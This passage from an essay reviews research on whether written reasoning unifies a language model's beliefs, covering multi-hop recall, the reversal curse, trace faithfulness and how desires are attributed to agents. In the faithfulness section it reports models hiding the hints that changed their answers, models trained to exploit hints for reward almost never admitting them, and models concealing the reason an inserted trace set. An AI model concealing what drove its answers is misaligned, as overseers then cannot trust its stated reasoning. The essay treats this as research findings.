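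A language model can struggle to use even a single stored fact without writing it down first. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people. They took a model that could give almost anyone's date of birth and had it practice saying whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After practice on 10,000 people, it was right about 76 percent of the time for people it had not practiced on, where guessing would give 50 percent. When it wrote down the month first, it was right 94 percent of the time. In a harder task, the model had to say which of two people had studied the higher-ranked college major, based on an arbitrary ranking of 100 majors. After practice on 50,000 people, direct answers were right 54 percent of the time, which is near chance, while writing out the steps raised the score to 99.6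 percent. Practice that included written steps did little to improve direct answers.

The difficulty was specific to stored facts. Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could say whether the sum of two small numbers was even without first writing out the sum. But when asked which of two celebrities born between 1900 and 1910 was older, it was right 52 percent of the time, although the researchers had checked that it could recall the birth dates.

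All these models are now old, and newer ones do better, though still unreliably. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off. Its questions, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", required combining a chain of facts from Wikidata, a public database. It used a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in it. The three models studied most closely, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, combined two such facts from memory between 37 and 64 percent of the time. When the prompt stated the two facts, all three got every question right, even with 16 other chains included as decoys. Those prompts used invented names so that the models couldn't rely on memory.

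So a written step should help mainly by moving facts from the weights into the text. This is an inference, because Detkov and colleagues never switched reasoning on. Results on longer chains of facts suggest that moving the facts into the text isn't always enough. With four facts, the three models scored 12 percent or less from memory. With all the facts in the prompt, Kimi fell from 99 percent at three facts to 29 percent at six, and the other two models fell to chance. The decline resembles the one Schwarz described in people. For six facts, a model probably has to write down the intermediate results as well as the facts.

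A model's training matters too. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), describes what may be the simplest possible two-hop question. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, matches each of three other people to the one who shares their birth year, and asks when one of the other three was born. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 percent. Models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) scored at most about 50 percent after training on a trillion tokens, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text were added. The models in *ImplicitHop* had up to 2.8 trillion parameters, which may be why the strongest of them handled two facts in a prompt so easily.

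Recent work also supports Balesni and colleagues' explanation. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model's lower layers correctly represent the middle link, but its upper layers have mostly learned to turn that representation into an output, not to reason from it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that rewriting the training facts can fix this. When facts were stored in the form in which the model would later read them, it combined them more often than it combined facts it had learned earlier. Training can therefore partly replace the written step a model would otherwise need.

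These results are good evidence for integration, since a model that writes down the first fact can then combine it with others it learned separately to reach an answer. But the facts in all of these tests agree with each other, unlike Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, where bringing the fragments together meant giving up a belief.

### Finding a fact that lacks a cue

Writing down an intermediate step helps only if the model can recall that step. The best-known case in which it often can't is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues named in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on sets of 30 invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 phrasings of each. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7 percent of the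 time. When the name came first, it could do so close to 0 percent of the time, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar gap in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This second test is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. When the prompt stated a fact in one order, the model could easily reverse it.

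Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adjusts the model so that A leads to B, but doesn't reward making B lead to A. Reasoning that starts from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" therefore contains nothing that leads to her son. The model can still find him indirectly, by thinking of famous actors and checking who their mothers are.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model trained to reason before answering and tested on Berglund and colleagues' invented facts. In a successful trace, the model recalled a fact in the forward direction, from name to description, and gave the name if the description matched the one in the question. Training improved its score measurably, but it still scored below a model that had the facts in its prompt. The paper calls strict reversal "a persistent challenge" even with reasoning. Guessing and checking names this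 way is also likely to get harder as the number of candidates grows.

Step-by-step reasoning can sometimes find a better route to a stored fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li asked GPT-4 for the Bible verse before a given one, it wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one, and recalled the verse with that number. This worked because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in many online Bibles, so the model could recall either one from the other. With *Pride and Prejudice*, which has no such numbering, GPT-4 could give the sentence after a given one 65.9 percent of the time, but the sentence before it only 0.8 percent of the time.

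Different training can reduce the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data for a one-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversed questions from near zero to 50 percent. But a model that answers in both directions may not store a single unified fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models that had overcome the curse through other changes to training. Their measurements are consistent with the models storing the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries, which would be two unconnected rows in the access table.

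The clearest evidence that current models mostly have trouble recalling facts, rather than storing them, comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper counts a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in both directions and in different wordings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33 percent. The models had the most trouble with rare facts and reversed questions, although in a multiple-choice format they recognized the answers to reversed questions as easily as any others.

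When Calderon and colleagues let the models reason first, the models recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The gains were largest for rare facts and reversed questions. Most of these questions asked for a single fact, which suggests that reasoning does more than combine facts.

Step-by-step reasoning might help a model recall facts by giving it more processing or by giving it a reminder. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations separately in two experiments on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. To provide processing without a reminder, one experiment replaced the model's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on an easier set. A single "Let me think."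 helped less, so the length mattered.

The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a reminder, with reasoning switched off. This list helped more than filler of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name. Its reasoning trace had listed the kings in order, and when the researchers gave it that list without the answer, it named the tenth king correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

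How much each kind of help contributes seems to depend on the measure. Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9 and 56.9 percent on the two sets of questions, so with a single attempt, meaningless filler accounts for more than three-quarters of the improvement. If the model has up to 100 attempts and needs only one correct answer, filler never matches real reasoning, while a short list of recalled facts recovers most of the gain. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that questions labeled as needing several steps benefited more than simple ones, although there were few multi-step questions and the margins of error were wide.

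Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar gain on trivia questions. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 45.2 percent of them correctly with reasoning off and 60.1 percent with it on. They then trained the model on trivia, rewarding only correct answers, which raised its score to 70.0 percent. The average reasoning trace grew slightly, from 94 tokens to 107, but the reasoning did not look better. Often the trained model wrote the right answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt write that the right reasoning for recall is whatever brings out the memory, even though a reader may see no logic in it.

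The length of a reasoning trace is an imperfect measure of how much inference a model does. Meaningless filler makes a trace longer without adding any steps, and Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that reasoning models may leave out steps needed to reach their answers.

### When more thinking does nothing, or does harm

Step-by-step reasoning can help a model recall true facts, but it can also mislead the model. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning traces. On the harder set of questions, traces with only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4 percent of the time, compared with 26.4 percent for traces with at least one false fact. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Hard questions probably produce more false facts as well as more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question.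 The gap shrank but did not disappear.

Too much extra processing can also hurt. On the harder questions, results improved as the filler grew to about 2,000 tokens, then fell steadily as it grew to 16,000. The filler had no content, so the model cannot have reasoned its way into an error, and something about the length must have caused the decline.

Models can retrieve the facts a question depends on and still answer it wrong, as they did in a test whose questions resemble Egan's blackout. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions that an adult should answer in seconds, in 20 categories of five. One is whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider, and another is whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a car. Any current model can state that a search needs a connection and that a car has to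 be at the agency to be returned, but eight models averaged 61 percent on the first question's category and 40 percent on the second's.

Reasoning raised overall scores slightly, from 77.3 to 80.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and from 70.7 to 74.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but its effect varied greatly by category.

| Category | Change for GPT-5.4, in points | Change for Claude Opus 4.6, in points |
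|---|---|---|
| Hints and sarcasm that a literal reading misses | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Using a broken device to fix itself | +6.7 | +20.0 |
| Objects that must be present, like the rental car | +13.3 | −6.7 |
| Words whose scope is easy to misread | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Common mistakes about physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |

Tang suggests that a model's first intuition is sometimes right and that longer deliberation leads it to a wrong answer. The categories contain too few answers to establish this. Tang describes ten runs of each question, but the reported totals are out of 300, which means three runs per question and 15 answers per category. The 26.7-point drop in physics is therefore a difference of four answers, which could come from just two questions. In two categories, reasoning helped one model and hurt the other, as one would expect if ordinary variation between attempts explained much of the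 pattern. The gain on hints and sarcasm is more credible because it was large in both models. The results show that an overall gain of three points can hide losses as well as gains, but they don't establish that reasoning hurts any particular kind of question.

Reasoning seems more dependable as a protection against misleading wording. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested whether models could keep track of what characters in a story believe, which psychologists call theory of mind. Claude scored perfectly on the classic stories with or without reasoning. The researchers then wrote 14 new problems with small changes meant to mislead a model. Claude got full marks on 10 of these with reasoning, compared with full marks on 4 and half marks on another 6 without it.

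One of the failures shows the kind of error that reasoning prevented. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, and labels it "nike shoes". Claude, answering without reasoning, said that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the box himself. The story already contained that fact, and Claude used it on a second look. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more consistent at finding solutions they can already reach, and does not give them a new way of understanding minds. This is a reasonable interpretation more than a finding, because the study used few problems and only one model whose reasoning could be switched off.

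Claude failed the other four problems with or without reasoning, and only GPT-5 earned even partial credit on any of them. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he would see the flower on the suitcase because it is in plain view. In the classic version, the object is hidden inside a container, so he would look in the wrong place. Claude went through the events correctly in its reasoning, but it called the problem a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The extra steps didn't help because none of them mentioned that Adu could see the flower.

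An average can hide a change like this, as it does in a larger set of results that de Haan and colleagues took from earlier work. OpenAI's o3-mini answered questions at three levels of reasoning effort. In each question, a character has either a true or a false belief about where something is.

| Effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
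| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

More reasoning made the model almost perfect at spotting false beliefs but much worse at recognizing true ones, which suggests it had become more likely to treat any character as mistaken. This did not happen with OpenAI's larger model o1, whose score on true-belief questions rose from 37 to 49 percent with more reasoning effort while its score on the others stayed above 95 percent.

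## Whether the written reasoning does the work and whether its results last

A model that writes out its steps often correctly answers questions it would otherwise get wrong, but the content of the steps may not be the reason. Gekhman and colleagues' model improved even when its trace only repeated "Let me think." Longer reasoning counts as integration only if the facts in the trace help cause the answer.

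Integration concerns a single decision, so its result doesn't need to last, but the larger hope that reasoning unifies a model's beliefs depends on lasting results. If a model combines two facts today and has to combine them again tomorrow, it isn't clear that its beliefs have changed at all.

### Planting a hint in the question

The best-known test changes the question rather than the trace. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its trace mentions the hint. *CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version. It hints only at wrong answers, uses only questions the model gets right without the hint, and offers no multiple-choice options, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

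In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints that change their answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 39 percent, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Models that had learned in training to exploit such hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

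Young ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public. The models' rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The exact figures depend on who or what does the judging. In earlier work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, which is a large difference but much smaller than the 50-point gap between the highest and lowest models.

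The hint test measures whether a trace reports everything that influenced the answer. Integration instead requires that the facts in the trace influenced the answer. Suppose a model must choose among four cities and writes down two facts that together rule out two of them. It then picks between the remaining two by following a professor's hint that it never mentions. The trace omits a cause of the answer, but the two facts still influenced it, since without them the model might have chosen one of the cities they ruled out.

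A hint that names the answer also takes no working out, so the model gains little by writing about it. The evaluation group METR used harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Among 21,272 traces in which a model needed written steps to use the hint, METR found only three in which the model plausibly hid both the steps and the hint.

A hint can influence a model's answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) took traces that models had written under the influence of a hint they didn't mention, and gave each trace to the same model with the original question but no hint. The model still considered the hinted answer more likely than it did with the trace it had written without the hint, so some of the hint's influence must have passed through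 the text. This held for the professor hint in all three models and on all three sets of questions. The models were small, and none was a specialized reasoning model. A trace may also state the hinted answer near its end, where the model can copy it.

### Cutting and altering the trace

Copying is a problem for experiments of this kind. Many of them corrupt part of a worked solution and count a changed answer as a sign that the model relied on that part. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) removed only the final line, "The answer is X", from solutions to grade-school math problems. In a model with 3 billion parameters, this reduced sensitivity to corruption near the end of the solution by a factor of nearly 20, so most of the apparent reliance on late reasoning steps had been reliance on that line.

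In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each sentence instead of corrupting them, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence. They tested three open models on math, logic and science problems, keeping only traces where reasoning had made a large difference to the answer. Confidence usually rose in one jump. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

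The jump often came early. Google's gemma-4 model tended to settle on its answer after 13 to 23 percent of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. The models often kept hedging and rechecking after that, but the answer stayed the same.

Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition math problems. The model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers in the steps up to the jump, and in 95 percent when they changed a fifth of the numbers in the later steps. The comparison is a little unfair, because in the first case they also deleted the later steps, where the model might have recovered, and in the second they left the early steps intact. Even so, the early steps clearly mattered, since damaging them often changed the answer.

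Longer reasoning does not necessarily integrate more, because a model can keep writing after it has settled on an answer. Length did go with changes of mind on one set of math problems, where gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 688 tokens when the model had favored a different answer along the way and 306 when it had not.

How much the steps matter also depends on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a small classifier to predict a model's final answer from its internal state partway through a trace. They compared it with a language model that read only the text so far. On a broad knowledge exam that mainly tests recall, the classifier could often identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions that take several steps, the two improved at almost the same rate. Stopping the reasoning once the classifier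 was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on the knowledge exam but only 30 percent on the science questions, with similar accuracy. Written steps therefore seem to matter most when a model has to combine information, as integration requires. The contrast was weaker in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than task difficulty.

Researchers can also add text to a trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which included Albert Einstein more than 99 percent of the time. They then began the model's trace with a decision to leave Einstein out, either for a mild reason (pseudoscientists had misused his name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). Across 50 such lists, the expected item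 appeared between 7 and 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and the reason. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models seldom gave the real reason if it was the extreme one, and the highest rate for any model was 17.9 percent.

So the text of a trace can control a model's answer. But the researchers wrote the resolution to avoid Einstein themselves, and it is more like an order than a fact. The experiment therefore can't show how often a model's own reasoning steps control its answer.

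*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on artificial grade-school math problems after swapping the traces between unrelated problems. The models never produced a valid trace, but they still correctly answered 82 percent of problems of familiar kinds. The paper points out that they may have done useful reasoning internally, but a correct answer at the end of a trace is not enough to show that the trace produced it.

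Together, the experiments support the view that reasoning can unify a model's beliefs on some questions. Written steps can change answers and matter most on multi-step problems, but much of a long trace may have no effect on the answer.

### The next conversation

Watson keeps whatever he works out, but a language model starts its next conversation without the trace unless someone saves it.

A model might separately learn two facts that Balesni and colleagues invented: Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. In one conversation, a user asks where Russ's spouse was born and lets the model reason. It writes down Hay's name, recalls Hay's birthplace, and answers correctly. The next day, the user asks the same question in a new conversation but tells the model to answer immediately, and it guesses a city. An access table for the model would look like this.

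| Choice condition | Probability that Russ's spouse was born in Showing |
|---|---|
| Day 1, answering immediately | About chance |
| Day 1, after writing down both facts | High |
| Day 2, answering immediately | About chance |
| Day 2, after writing down both facts again | High |

The third row has to match the first, because the same weights and prompt give the same probabilities. If Elga and Rayo's rule of updating every row applied to facts like these, all the rows would have had high probabilities as soon as the model first worked out the answer.

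Letting the model reason on the second day may also fail, because the question may not lead it to the facts. If the user asks for ideas for a surprise party for Russ's spouse, a trace about cakes and guest lists will never reach Showing.

Even within one long task, models seem to rely less on remembering conclusions than on working them out again. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studied agents, models that act over many turns, and compared the effect of writing new reasoning at each turn with that of keeping old reasoning in view. In one comparison, keeping old reasoning had at most 7.6 percent of the effect of writing new reasoning. The two effects can't always be separated, though. When the agents' history was in plain text and showed only their past commands, they mostly stopped reasoning, so deleting the old reasoning also removed most of the new.

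### Keeping notes

The simplest remedy is to save the conclusion as text and include it in later prompts. A note that Russ's spouse was born in Showing would let the model answer immediately, since models use facts in a prompt much more reliably than facts in their weights. But the note helps only in conversations where the system supplies it. If the system has to search a large store of notes, the search needs a cue, just as recall from the weights does.

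Notes also take up space, so systems often compress them. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) tested repeated summarizing, with each round cutting the text to about a sixth of its length. After three rounds, the model retained 31.5 percent of the facts about particular events and 36.3 percent of the corrections it had received about how to do things. Each summary replaces the one before, so a later round can't recover what an earlier one dropped.

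Other designs attach a trainable memory to a model whose weights stay fixed. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (2026) tested six such designs on conversations spread over 30 sessions. Without memory, the model's score on questions about past sessions stayed flat. With three of the designs, it rose by less than 0.2 percent between the first session and the last.

### Training a model on its own conclusions

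The alternative is to change the weights, but simply training on new text as the model reads it does not work well. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) gave a model 100 new facts. Its recall score was 0.80 with the facts in the prompt but 0.30 with the facts written into the weights. A single training step on a new fact had no effect.

A better approach is to train the model on what follows from a fact as well as on the fact itself. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. Their method starts with a set of statements from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes other statements that each one implies or contradicts, then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The method picks the most probable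 combination of true and false labels that contains no conflict, and the researchers train the model on the statements labeled true.

Picking the highest-scoring combination gives a simple rule for resolving conflicts, which Elga and Rayo's theory lacks. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" and 0.9 to "Emperor Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan", but recognizes that they can't both be true. Keeping only the first scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, keeping only the second scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and rejecting both scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The method therefore keeps only the second, even though the model had thought each more likely true than not.

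The table shows the main gains. The baseline in the first two rows is the original model with a few examples in its prompt, and the new training for those rows used only statements the model had generated itself. The baseline in the other rows is a model trained on the new facts alone.

| Test | Comparison | Deductive closure training |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether claims are true | 71.7% | 83.5% |
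| Calling two contradictory claims both true (lower is better) | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Naming a celebrity from a parent, after learning the parent from the celebrity | 2.2% | 48.3% |
| Questions that depend on 10 new facts | 0.7% | 41.7% |
| Questions that depend on 1,000 new facts | 4.1% | 15.4% |

The second row comes closest to measuring fragmentation. Its pairs include the claims that the actress Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland. The model accepted both claims in a pair about a third of the time before training and about a fifth of the time afterward, though training gave it no new outside information.

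The last two rows give the best result among several versions of the method. An external store of notes scored 15.3 percent with 10 new facts and 11.4 percent with 1,000, so training had a large advantage with 10 facts but a small one with 1,000. Reversed questions that weren't about parents improved much less than those that were, reaching only 10.7 and 15.7 percent. Akyürek and colleagues also trained on only one layer of implications, so a model that learned this way where Russ's spouse was born would not automatically learn what follows from combining that with a third fact.

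Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a larger gain with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Using Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, they confirmed that the model could reverse almost all of the facts when the training text was in its prompt, but almost none after ordinary training. They then had a model write out what it could infer from the training text, including reversals and links between documents, and added these inferences to the training data. The model trained on this larger set did about as well as the one with the training text in its prompt.

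Some inferences remained hard. In a larger set of invented facts about categories of animals and objects, the model learned only which broader category certain categories belonged to and had to infer the rest. Even putting the facts in the prompt helped very little. Lampinen and colleagues describe the overall approach as an example of what the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls "learning by thinking". Computation can make information already in the training data easier to use, though it can't add any.

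But training may not keep the conclusion available permanently. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models one fact after another, then examined the facts they could no longer answer questions about. When training had repeated the same statement, about 69 percent of the original increase in that statement's probability remained. Most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. The older fact was still partly stored, but questions no longer brought it out, so training had created a new fragment. Teaching each fact through varied examples largely prevented this.

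### One belief state or another row

If a model has to work out a conclusion again in each conversation, whether it believes that conclusion between conversations depends on what belief requires. For Elga and Rayo, a high probability in one row is not enough, because the stuck crossword solver would then believe both that "dreamt" is an English word and that it isn't. The whole table has to predict the behavior of someone who holds the belief. Their example, from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, is someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. This person will say so when asked, look there when they want a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, and be surprised to find none.

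By that standard, a model could count as believing that Russ's spouse was born in Showing if it nearly always reasons before acting and nearly always reaches the conclusion when it matters. People also work some things out afresh each time, and we still say they believe them. But the standard is demanding for a model, because it has to reach the conclusion when planning a party as well as when asked directly. Even a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time will succeed in five separate conversations in a row only 59 percent of the time.

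For most models, then, reasoning is better described as adding one more condition under which the model makes choices than as unifying its beliefs. The model can use both facts together when it reasons, but its behavior in every other situation stays the same.

The difference is clearest when beliefs conflict. Lewis gave up two of his beliefs about Princeton and no longer had the old directions to act on. A model that notices the same conflict in its trace can reach the same conclusion, but its weights still contain both old directions. In the next conversation, it could again point across Nassau Street for north, or settle the conflict by giving up a different belief.

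## How joining beliefs changes which desires fit an agent's actions

A model that recalls a relevant fact while reasoning may choose differently from the same model answering immediately. Someone who sees both choices learns something about what the model wants, but how much depends on what they can assume about its beliefs and on whether its values stayed the same in between.

### Searching for pairs

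Attributing beliefs and desires to an agent means looking for a probability function P, which gives how likely the agent thinks each possibility is, and a value function V, which gives how much the agent wants each possibility. A pair of P and V fits a choice if the chosen option has the highest expected value, which is the average of V over the option's possible results, weighted by P.

Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, follows Lewis in imagining an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. The interpreter looks for the beliefs and values that best fit Karl's evidence and choices. If several pairs tie for best, the usual view is that there is no fact about which one is right.

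V covers only intrinsic values, which don't depend on what the agent believes. Someone who cares about children may stop wanting to give to a children's charity after learning that it wastes money, but V stays the same because they still care about children. If V included desires like the one to give to that charity, learning a fact could count as a change in values.

A desire is determinate to the extent that few pairs of probability and value functions fit the agent's behavior and those that fit agree about V. Doubling every value or adding 5 to each leaves every choice the same, so those differences don't count. But two value functions that rank outcomes in the same order can still lead to different choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the probability of rain is 0.6, and a walker assigns 5 to staying dry with an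 umbrella, 0 to getting wet and 10 to walking dry without one. The expected value of taking the umbrella is 5 and that of leaving it is 4, so the walker takes it. If the values are 4, 2 and 8, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected value of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker leaves it.

Infinitely many pairs of beliefs and desires usually fit an agent's actions, so counting the pairs doesn't show whether new evidence has made a desire more determinate. It has if it rules out some of the value functions that used to fit without adding any new ones.

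Determinacy differs from consistency between attempts. An agent that picks the same option a hundred times out of a hundred is perfectly consistent, but many sets of values may fit its choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) models choice using a number, α, for how closely the agent follows expected value. At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows it becomes more likely to pick the option with the highest expected value. In simulations, Helzner could recover α quite precisely from the agent's choices, but the estimates of its beliefs and values barely improved on the starting assumptions, because many combinations of the two explained the same choices. An observer can therefore know that an agent reliably does what it thinks best without knowing its beliefs or values.

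Having determinate values is also different from having stable ones. If an agent gives to one charity every year and learns nothing new about it, the tenth donation is no better evidence of the agent's motive than the first. And an agent's values might be clear from its choices every year but still change from one year to the next.

### Two charities

Suppose an agent must give some money to charity A or charity B. When it answers quickly, it relies on a belief fragment formed mostly from publicity. In that fragment, A has a 0.9 probability of reaching children and B has a 0.6 probability. A separate fragment contains the news that A has closed most of its field offices. Once the agent joins the two fragments, its probability that A reaches children drops to 0.1.

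| What the agent might want | Choice before joining (A 0.9, B 0.6) | Choice after joining (A 0.1, B 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| To help children | A | B |
| To favor A's well-known name | A | A |
| To avoid well-known charities | B | B |

If the agent picks A when it answers quickly, it doesn't want to avoid well-known charities, but the other two candidate desires both fit. Its choice after joining the fragments rules out one of them. If it picks B, only the wish to help children fits both choices. If it picks A again, only the wish to favor A's name fits both.

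An agent might also care about both helping children, with weight w, and favoring A's name, with weight 1 − w. Before the agent joins its beliefs, A is worth 0.9w + (1 − w) and B is worth 0.6w. A is ahead for every w from 0 to 1, so the quick choice of A fits any value of w. After joining, A is worth 0.1w + (1 − w), and B is ahead whenever w is more than 2/3. Choosing B would then narrow w to the top third of the range, while choosing A would narrow it to the bottom two-thirds.

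These eliminations depend on seeing both choices. If the agent always reasons at length, an observer sees only the choice of B, which fits both a wish to help children and a wish to avoid well-known charities. The quick choice of A also fit two desires, so the considered choice is no more informative by itself. The observer learns more by watching the agent choose under two sets of beliefs and assuming that its values stayed the same. Elliott calls this assumption Static Values and notes that Lewis, whose own argument relied on it, called it a "dire" oversimplification.

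If values do stay the same, integration entails stabilization under three conditions. The observer must keep a record of the agent's earlier choices and the beliefs behind them, must know what the agent came to believe, and must find that the remaining candidate values favor different options under the joined beliefs. The agent's next choice then rules out at least one of those candidates, and any candidate ruled out by an earlier choice stays ruled out.

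Different desires often lead to the same option after beliefs are joined. Suppose the quick fragment had given A a probability of 0.3, and the forgotten news that A had opened new offices raised it to 0.9. Before joining, an agent that wants to help children picks B and an agent that favors A's name picks A. After joining, both pick A. An observer who sees only the considered choice then knows less about what the agent wants than one who saw only the quick choice, as with Egan's friend on the sofa. Whether the candidate desires favor different options or the same one after joining depends on the facts, and longer reasoning doesn't make either result more likely.

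### Split answers, new values and missed facts

The table assumes that an agent gives one answer after joining its beliefs. But a model asked ten times might pick B six times and A four times. Perhaps six traces mention the closed offices, while the other four mention only A's good ratings. An observer who knows which facts each trace used can use this split to distinguish between possible desires. An agent that wants to help children would pick B in the six cases and A in the four, while an agent that favors A's name would pick A every time. The answers are inconsistent, but the desire is more determinate than if all ten traces had overlooked the offices and picked A.

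An observer who sees only the final answers can't draw this conclusion, because agents with different desires can choose B equally often. Under Helzner's rule for choice, an agent that has joined its beliefs and cares only about children picks B 60 percent of the time if it follows expected value loosely (α of about 0.8). So does an agent that follows expected value much more closely (α of 10) but is almost evenly torn between the children and A's name (w of about 0.69).

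*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) handles this trade-off by estimating preferences and decision habits together from a language model's choices in a multi-round game. The habits include how precisely the model follows its preferences, whether it tends to repeat itself, how often it plans only one step ahead and how often it lapses. The method carries uncertainty about these habits into the preference estimates, which avoids overconfidence but can't resolve ambiguity that the choices leave open.

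Ten reasoning traces that all end in B can mislead an observer more than a split between A and B would. Suppose the traces reach B through a value that played no part in the quick answers, such as a preference for charities that pay their staff well. An observer who assumes the agent's values are fixed will combine the quick choice of A with the ten choices of B and wrongly conclude that the agent wants to help children. One desire has replaced another, but the observer treats the later choices as narrowing down a desire the agent had all along.

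The error could be exposed by a different choice, in which the agent sees all the facts, A reaches children with probability 0.6 and B with 0.1, and B still pays its staff better. An agent that wants to help children picks A, and one that cares about pay picks B. Reading the traces takes less effort but is less reliable, since the experiments with hints showed that a trace can leave out what changed the answer.

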